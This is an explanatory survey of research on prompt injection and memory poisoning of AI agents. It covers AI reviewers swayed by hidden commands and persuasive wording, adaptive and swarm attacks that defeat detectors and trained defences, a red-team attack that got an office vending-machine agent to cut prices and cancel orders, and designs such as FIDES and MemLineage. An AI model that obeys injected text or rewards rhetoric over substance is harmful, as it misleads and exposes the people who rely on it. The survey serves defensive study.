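AI reviewers of scientific papers are convenient for testing judgement, because experimenters can keep the research the same and change how the paper presents it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports tests of a different kind of influence, in which researchers inserted hidden commands after a paper's conclusion to sway AI reviewers. The reviewing system developed in that study had the smallest average change in score, but the standard deviation was as high as 2.46 points, so individual papers could still gain or lose a lot. Another system may have resisted better because the model that combined its reviews never received the inserted instruction. Withholding text in this way can't protect a reviewer from persuasive prose, because the reviewer has to read the paper.

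The clearest evidence that rhetoric biases AI graders comes from tests on work with known faults. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), AI graders often gave flawed solutions higher marks when they contained persuasive language. The solutions were otherwise unchanged, so the higher marks are hard to justify. All the models tested were vulnerable, and combining several persuasive techniques increased the effect. When graders compared two solutions, persuasion could reverse a correct ranking.

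Research papers are harder to judge. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each in a confident and a cautious style. The instructions required it to preserve the methods, results and scope of the claims. Six AI reviewers scored the versions separately from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance:

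| Reviewer | Confident / cautious version scored higher | Only the confident / only the cautious version accepted | Variation between repeated reviews (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% | 1.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0% | 0.49 |
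| GLM-4.7 | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% | 0.85 |

If the differences were only chance, decisions would change about equally often in both directions, so the gap between the two acceptance figures is a better guide to bias than either figure alone. The gap is about 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 5 for Gemini, whose scores varied a lot even when it reviewed the same paper again. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision because they scored nearly everything well above the threshold.

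Much of this looks like a penalty for caution, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe it as a reward for confidence. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions were also unusually hedged, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores in all three models the researchers tried this on.

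Both versions report the same research, so a reviewer is wrong to trust the cautious one less. That mistake might still be reasonable for a reviewer who had only the paper, because authors normally hedge to show how sure they are. There is less reason to treat a native or non-native style of English as relevant, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference for either.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models rewrote 120 ICLR papers to strengthen or weaken each of six rhetorical features, and five AI reviewers scored the results. Emphasising a paper's comparisons with other work raised its overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised the score by 0.19, and more modest ones lowered it by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary and grammar made almost no difference.

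After rewriting, papers that had first received low scores tended to score higher, and papers with high scores tended to score lower. This does not show that rhetoric helps weak papers, because a very low score is often partly bad luck and a second review would tend to be higher anyway. Comparing opposite versions of the same paper is more reliable, since both start from the same original score. Versions with opposite emphasis on evidence differed by 13 percentage points in their chance of scoring at least 6, which the researchers treated as a weak acceptance.

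Some of that difference may also be legitimate. The rewriting models could change captions, tables and the presentation of results, so the emphatic version may have helped reviewers find evidence that was hard to spot in the original. Li and colleagues partly addressed this with a stricter prompt, which demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but sensitivity to rhetoric did not consistently fall, and the gain from emphasising evidence rose from 0.20 to 0.38. Reasonable inference is a less convincing explanation when reviewers still respond this strongly to presentation after being told to disregard it.

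Instructions worked somewhat better on shopping agents, in a test of product position rather than promotional wording. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that telling an agent to ignore a product's position in a list reduced the effect of position but did not remove it. If an experimenter shuffles the list, position is unrelated to quality, so any preference for certain positions is a bias. In a real shop, a product may be near the top because customers like it or because the seller paid to be there, and an agent that sees only the list cannot tell which.

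## Tests of trained resistance and detection

Most defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning, like the instruction to ignore a product's position, rely on a model to disregard text that should not influence it. The model may be either the agent's own or a second one acting as a guard. The protection depends on how well that model can tell hostile text from ordinary text, including hostile text unlike anything in its training.

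### How the defences work

The simplest defences change only the prompt. In spotlighting, the harness puts special markers around some of the text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from retrieved material. In prompt sandwiching, the harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. The invoice assistant would read the request, then the morning's emails, then the request again.

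Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists the sources as the system prompt, the developer, the user and tool responses. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source. A command hidden in an email reaches the assistant in a tool response, so the assistant should follow the approval rule instead. The ranking helps less with the false note of Harlow Print's bank details, because the note contradicts no instruction.

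Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data and rewards the model for resisting them while it finishes its task. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini on realistic scenarios containing injections from an automated attacker. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the researchers found that this made attacks succeed less often without much effect on ordinary tasks.

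Detectors are separate classifiers that scan a model's inputs or outputs and block any they label unsafe. Most are small language models trained on known attacks and harmless prompts.

Two other defences look for signs that a text has diverted a model. Data Sentinel gives a model the untrusted text and asks it to repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON compares the agent's tool calls across two runs. The first run is normal, and the second uses the same tool results but replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise them. A call that appears in both runs probably didn't come from the user's request, so MELON flags the tool results as hostile. Like noninterference, this is a counterfactual test, but it removes the user's request instead of the outsider's text.

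### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a published collection of injections written by people who had never seen the defence. A real attacker can mount an adaptive attack, in which they try an injection, see it fail and revise it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One of their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks with planted prompt injections. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The researchers then ran an automated search in which a language model proposed variations on an attack, software scored them, and the best became the starting point for the next round. Attack success rose above 95% for both defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

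Two of the 12 defences are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model. The other ten bear on prompt injection:

| Defence | What it relies on | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
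| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Dummy task with a secret key | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the rows aren't a ranking. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, showed them the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Security researchers usually assume that an opponent knows how a defence works, so this is a fair way to test whether someone can break it. It doesn't show how hard that would be for a criminal who gets less feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

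The attacker behind MELON's 76% did not know about the second run. Some injections happened to trigger the harmful call only when the user's real request was present. MELON's approach is reasonable, but it can only detect injections that work regardless of what the user has asked for.

Human attackers, taken together, succeeded more often than automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, and on a selected set of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is between many people and one program, but a company whose agent reads email from anyone is also exposed to many potential attackers.

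### Training against an attacker that learns

Research on image classifiers had already shown that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. The training that did help generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned. Wallace and colleagues applied this idea to language models with an attacker called GPT-Red, which they trained alongside a group of defending models. Each round of training has five steps:

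1. The software picks a task, a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and a harmful goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits one attack.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and finishes the task.
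5. Training updates both models.

With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. Adding more defenders made it look for each one's particular weakness. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the same stage of training for its recent GPT-5 models, and trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks.

The largest reported gain is against forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues also studied. GPT-5.1, which had learned the instruction hierarchy without this kind of opponent, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks. Some of the shortfall may come from scoring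 errors and ambiguous cases, which can keep any model below 100%.

These are OpenAI's measurements of its own model, and much of the testing used GPT-Red, the attacker that had supplied the training data. In a copy of a 2025 contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6. A different attacker might try kinds of attack that GPT-Red never learned. Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks that people had written for the contest and, after checking one misgraded case by hand, found that none worked. But replayed attacks are another fixed test, because the people who wrote them could not revise them against GPT-5.6.

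GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red succeeded with a message made to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. The message resembles the injected data that Choi and colleagues describe, which ranking instructions by source does not prevent.

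### Counting attempts

Contests let people who did not build a defence test it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with support from AI developers and government institutes. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. For an attempt to succeed, the agent usually had to take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

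Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded only 0.5% of the time, but contestants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that contestants in an earlier contest on the same platform managed only about one violation in every 25 chats, but broke every agent.

Repetition accounts for much of the gap. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

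P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 150, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. An attacker who can send the invoice assistant 150 emails would therefore probably succeed at least once, even though the assistant resists 99% of attempts.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose the 1% average comes from one scenario in a hundred where the agent always fails, and 99 where it never does. Then 150 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of success. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 lie between these extremes. It faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of the 37. They broke 13, so the agent's weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain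 scenarios, although contestants did not spread their attempts evenly.

Attackers also learn from failure, which can raise their chances over time. In the contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Contestants had an advantage over a stranger because they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they had only one turn to trigger it, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a longer exchange.

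Persistence matters for prompt defences as well. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker, posing as the user, try ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the defended versions had suffered a complete leak. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds. Each of the five single defences that relied on a model eventually suffered a severe leak:

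| Defence | Round of the severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority labels in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |

The priority labels were only words in the prompt, so this was not a test of a model trained on the instruction hierarchy.

A filter written in ordinary code, outside the model, let through no detected leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter blocked answers containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring also looked for matching text, so both could have missed a secret in disguised form. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells a tool that the paper recommends.

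### Agent swarms against Gemini 4 Argon

By late 2026 the contest attacks had become much less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) cites a Google DeepMind safety report in which recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from Gray Swan's contest. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues ask whether developers have therefore solved prompt injection.

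They built 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated action for the attacker to trigger. For example, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record some health readings. The action is usually harmless. This shows more directly whether the model follows instructions from the wrong source, since a model might refuse an obvious theft because it recognised the crime, even though it had accepted the attacker's text as an instruction. An attack counted as a success only if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right details, in its next turn.

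The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 attacks, which gave the swarm 320 queries per scenario. The agents shared notes within their teams and could see the best attempts so far. They started with a stock of strategies from earlier runs against an older Gemini model. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt. All columns but the last cover the first 150 queries:

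| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
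| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant, but it still failed in 34 of the 100 scenarios when the swarm used its full budget. An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker is too weak. Argon would have had a perfect score if Kurakin and colleagues had used only the three Flash models as attackers. The last three models in the table, whose weights are publicly available, resisted very little, even though they do well on general tests of ability.

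The 34% is consistent with the rate of under 1% on replayed attacks. If attempts were independent, a 34% success rate over 320 queries would imply a success rate per query of 1 − 0.66^(1/320), or about 0.13%. Argon can therefore resist well over 99% of individual attempts and still fail in a third of the scenarios against a persistent attacker. The two tests also differ in their targets, since the contest required harmful actions.

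A strong model can also do well against a collection of replayed attacks mainly because few of them ever worked on a strong model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful contest attacks on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, succeeded on Opus. Most of the attacks in their collection had originally worked on the less robust models.

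The swarm did much better when it could learn from its successes. In the main tests, its stock of strategies stayed fixed. In one variation, Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with an empty stock and added each strategy that succeeded, and the defender's resistance at 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%. An attacker who can practise on many similar targets may therefore do considerably better than the main results suggest. Letting the attacker read the defender's reasoning also helped. With Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%. Developers who show an agent's reasoning so that people can oversee it may also be giving attackers useful feedback.

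Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model for these tests. Gemini's users have more protection than this, since Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* describes defences around the model as well as training. In a smaller test with those protections on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 queries in each, and succeeded in six. That test used a weaker attacker, a smaller budget and openly malicious goals, so it doesn't show how much the outer protections would have helped in the main test. None of the tests included GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's figures have no comparable check.

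### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector that performs well can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose the invoice assistant's memory holds 10,000 items, ten of which are poisoned. A detector catches 95% of poisoned items and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%

A clerk could check about 110 flagged items in a day and find nearly all the poisoned records. But if the harness deleted flagged items automatically, it would lose about ten good records for every poisoned one. These might include the correct bank details that would otherwise counter a false note. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make false alarms about as common as true ones.

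The sum also treats the 95% as fixed, although an attacker can choose wording that the detector often misses. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose model to look for injections, on two versions of the same memory attacks. PromptArmor caught 85% of the attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact. At 6%, it would find fewer than one of the ten poisoned items and raise just as many false alarms. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none in either version. PromptArmor's pattern matches the MPBench results.

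A monitor might do better by reading the model's internal activity instead of the text. It could record that activity when the context contains only the user's request and again after the model has read the retrieved material, then use a classifier to judge from the difference whether the model has taken up a new task. Using probes, Ye and colleagues found that role confusion correlated with successful attacks. This suggests that internal activity contains detectable signs of an attack, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would work against an attacker trying to evade it. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether such probes could catch attacks that don't show in the agent's final answer.

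A monitor of this kind would have limits even if it worked. It needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack. It could flag a legitimate change of task, as when the user tells the assistant to follow the instructions in finance's email thread. It could also miss the effect of slanted reviews, which could change the assistant's choice of printer without changing its task.

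### Screening what goes into memory

Torres and colleagues also built a defence specifically for memory. Their attack arrives as an email or calendar invitation, and they tried 16 versions of it on five memory systems, each with four models. Without a defence, the agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60%. A standard injection from AgentDojo almost always failed against three of the five systems, so a conventional test would have made those systems look safe.

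The defence, AM-Sentry, can act at two points. A saving policy decides whether a new item may enter memory, and a retrieval screen checks stored items before they reach the agent's context. The policy comes in three levels. At the lowest, a language model simply decides whether an item looks useful. At the middle level, it gives the item four scores from 0 to 1, and ordinary code combines them:

- Usefulness = 0.6 × expected use + 0.4 × reliability
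- Vulnerability = type of content × (1 − origin)

The policy stores an item if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An item's type scores 1.0 for instructions, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for plain facts. Its origin scores 1.0 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0 for an unknown source.

These rules would let through the false note about Harlow Print's bank details. If the model treats the note as contact details from a client's email, its vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, far below the limit. The vulnerability would be only 0.1 even if the source were unknown. If the model also rates the note as essential and moderately reliable, its usefulness is 0.8 and the policy stores it. The formula mainly guards against instructions, and a false fact from almost any source can get past it. In the experiments, this level still admitted 70–84% of the poisoned items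 when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects any item that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a second model checks for signs that the item has manipulated the first. With three of the four models, this cut the share of poison stored to 15% on average. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, handled the checklist poorly and admitted 77%. Adding the retrieval screen brought the average success rate of the whole attack below 12% for the other three models and to 20% for Llama.

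The defences made most models only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then asked them to recall facts and carry out tasks. For agents using the A-Mem memory system, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered the match between their answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's score fell more because it blocked many legitimate items. Scores also fell more for agents using ExpeL, which stores past plans of action instead of facts, as the policy became stricter.

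A strict screen is most likely to do harm when a legitimate change looks like an attack. A genuine notice that Harlow Print has moved banks would redirect payments, as a forged one would, and could come from a similar address. The simulated week included changes to earlier information, such as extended deadlines, but with 32 events in total, it could include only a few. An accounts department would need to know how often the screen rejects real changes of bank details, and whether it alerts anyone when it does.

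Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. They tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who did not know about it, so its results are comparable to the low rates that Nasr and colleagues started from before letting the attacker adapt.

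## Proofs about system design

AM-Sentry and the other defences tested so far work only if some model resists or recognises hostile text. A different approach assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and uses ordinary software to limit the consequences. Its main technique is information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules on what the data may influence. These rules apply however persuasive the hostile text is, so researchers can prove what the rules prevent, given certain assumptions.

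### Planning before reading

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a planner model can use tools but does not read untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use this pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains.

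Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It handles a request in four steps:

1. The planner reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a plan in the form of a program. The program determines which tools can run and in what order.
2. The software runs the program. When a step needs a fact from an email or web page, the quarantined model reads the text and returns the fact.
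3. The software tracks where each value came from as it passes from one step to the next.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values in the call against a policy.

An email cannot add a step to the program, because the planner writes the program before anything opens the email. This order also makes the design inflexible. Qu and colleagues point out that planning without untrusted content severely restricts an agent whose decisions must depend on what its tools return. For example, if the user says "do what finance asks in this thread", the tools needed depend on emails the planner has not read.

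### Labels and variables in FIDES

FIDES lets the planner choose its steps as it goes along, but hides untrusted text from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the more restrictive labels:

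- Integrity: trusted only if both x and y are trusted
- Permitted readers: readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Alice, Ben and Carol may read a trusted report, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read an untrusted email, then a text that combines the two is untrusted, and only Ben and Carol may read it.

When a tool returns results, the software checks the label on each field. If a field is less trusted than the planner's current context, the software stores its content in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without seeing the content. It can also ask the quarantined model a question about the content, and the answer goes into a new untrusted variable.

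If these options are not enough, the planner can open the variable. The text then enters its context, and everything the planner decides afterwards counts as untrusted. The planner's level drops as it would under MITRE's low-water mark policy, but the variables let the agent avoid this drop as long as it can work without reading the text.

The software checks a policy before every tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the choice of action and all the values in it are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Owners can relax the first rule for particular fields, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

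FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answers to a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a set of named fields. A yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner take consequential actions even after seeing such an answer.

### The invoice assistant under these rules

Suppose the user asks the invoice assistant to pay the approved invoices that arrived this morning. One email contains the hidden command to skip approval. The payment tool takes an invoice number, an account and an amount, and rejects any invoice number that is not in finance's approval table. The policy requires the account to come from the company's supplier register, but lets the invoice number and amount come from emails because invoices arrive by email.

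The planner fetches the emails but receives only variable names in place of their text. It has the quarantined model extract the invoice number and amount from each email. That model reads the hidden command and may try to follow it, but it can only fill in the two fields. The planner then calls the payment tool, which rejects the invoice because finance has not approved it. The command therefore does not add a payment or remove the approval check.

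Another supplier has an approved invoice for £490, and its email contains text that leads the quarantined model to return £4,900. The invoice number is in the approval table, the account is in the register, and the amount is below the £5,000 limit, so the software pays ten times what the company owes without breaking any rule. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness and give a milder example, in which an email gets the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They note that a stricter policy could require the values themselves to be trusted.

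For the invoice, that means taking the amount from finance's table. But in FIDES, the result of a lookup inherits the labels of its inputs, so if the assistant looks up an amount using an invoice number from an email, the amount also counts as untrusted. The planner could instead fetch the whole list of approved invoices first, then ask the quarantined model whether each one arrived this morning. Every value in the payment would then be trusted, and the emails would contribute only a yes or no for each invoice. A supplier could still make that answer false and get an approved invoice paid on the wrong day.

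Limiting the size of an answer protects the planner from hidden instructions but does not make the answer true, so the wording of a yes-or-no question still matters. If the planner asked the quarantined model whether finance had approved an invoice, and the model took its answer from the supplier's email, a false "yes" would be enough for an attacker to steal the money.

### What the guarantee covers

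Costa and colleagues show that their design can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires:

public part of g(d₁) = public part of g(d₂)

Under this property, an outsider would have seen the same result if the agent had taken exactly the same steps with different secrets. The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If an assistant writes to a debt adviser only when its user's private diary mentions debts, the adviser learns something about the diary even if the message never quotes it. Noninterference would also rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use hardly any tools with publicly visible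 effects.

This formal property is about leaks. Protection against injected commands comes from the rule that untrusted data cannot drive a consequential action, and that rule depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are honest, and the tools do what their descriptions say.
- Every label is correct when the data enters the system.
- The policy forbids everything that the owner would want it to forbid.

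The planner can still misunderstand an honest request. Costa and colleagues also do not account for information that leaks through the timing or size of network messages.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With its policy checks off, FIDESrduced that number to 21. Those attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any design tested, including the ordinary agent.

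These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues reclassified by hand. In some, the benchmark had recorded a successful attack even though the policy had blocked the action. In others, the attack only changed some text or caused an action that the policy allowed. A score of zero therefore means that no attack got past the policy, though the agent may still have sent inaccurate messages.

### The cost in completed tasks

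The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The last column adds up the tasks that a fixed series of tool calls could solve whatever the data contained, which is roughly the most that FIDES should complete under these policies:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks with a fixed series of steps |
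|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 57.1 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also want to compare it with an agent that has no checks. With GPT-4o, the unchecked agent completes 84% of tasks and FIDES completes 50%, on a simple average of the four settings.

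A better model would recover some of this loss. In travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%. A better model would help little in banking, because FIDES already completes nearly as many tasks there as the design should allow. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Once the agent has read the file, the policy blocks the payment. However capable the planner, the payment would require a looser policy or a trusted source for the bill.

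Luck also explains some of the completed tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see transaction amounts but not descriptions. It judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which the benchmark counted as a success.

### How a note loses its origin

Labels protect an agent's memory only if they stay attached to what it stores. Suppose the assistant reads the email with Harlow Print's false bank details and saves a note in its own words. If the harness records the assistant as the author and drops the link to the email, the note looks like the assistant's own conclusion. A month later, nothing in the record marks it as untrusted.

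A digital signature does not help here, because it can prove only that the assistant wrote the note and that nobody has altered it since, and both are true. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a scripted agent that summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted and let the agent send an email based on it.

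*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering and describes two other ways to do it. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's content, as when the assistant sends the false account number to a formatting tool and gets it back labelled as the tool's output. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

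### Tracing a note's ancestors

MemLineage records each note's ancestry. When the agent saves a note, the software signs it, enters it in a log that makes later tampering detectable, and lists the stored items that were in the context at the time. Each of these parents gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the note. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a note takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

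level(note) = max { level(parent) : weight(parent, note) > τ }

Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks the notes the call relies on and can refuse the call if any note has level 2 or 3. The agent can still use those notes to answer questions.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if a chain of links leads from an untrusted item to a later note, and every link has a weight above τ, the later note is untrusted too. The proof works through the chain one link at a time, showing that each untrusted item makes the next one untrusted. How useful the result is depends on how accurate the weights are.

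The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. This keeps every recorded link, but a note about office supplies becomes untrusted just because a stranger's email was in the context when the agent wrote it. A second model can estimate the weights more finely, but an attacker may fool that model too. The third option is to measure the agent's attention to each parent, which requires access to the model's internals.

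Estimated weights can also shrink over several rounds of summarising. If the judge gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before, the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, so MemLineage treats it as trusted by default.

Ouyang and Hou themselves report this failure and two others. An attack also gets through if the agent saves a note without recording its parent, or if the attacker pushes the parent's weight below the threshold. Stricter settings stopped all three attacks in scripted tests. However, refusing every sensitive action based on a note with no recorded parent also blocked a genuine instruction the user had saved directly.

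Most of the MemLineage tests fix the behaviour of both attacker and agent in advance, so they show that the software follows its rules but don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. In a small test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unauthorised call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) without a defence. It never did so with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate with the defence could still be as high as 16%.

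MemLineage can also repair a tool call instead of refusing it. If a payment amount came from an email but a trusted bill gives a different one, the software uses the bill's figure. In the invoice example, it would replace the email's £4,900 with finance's £490. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, rules for individual fields blocked every value from the attacker and allowed nine of the user's intended actions. A rule that distrusted the whole context allowed none of them.

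### Fixing authority when the note is written

Louck argues that an item's authority should not depend on anything an attacker can change, including its wording and its estimated links. In Louck's design, TMA-NM, the software sets an item's permissions when the item enters memory, based on the channel it came through. A note that the agent derives from untrusted content stays untrusted however the agent words it. A trusted tool's output is also untrusted if any of the tool's input was untrusted.

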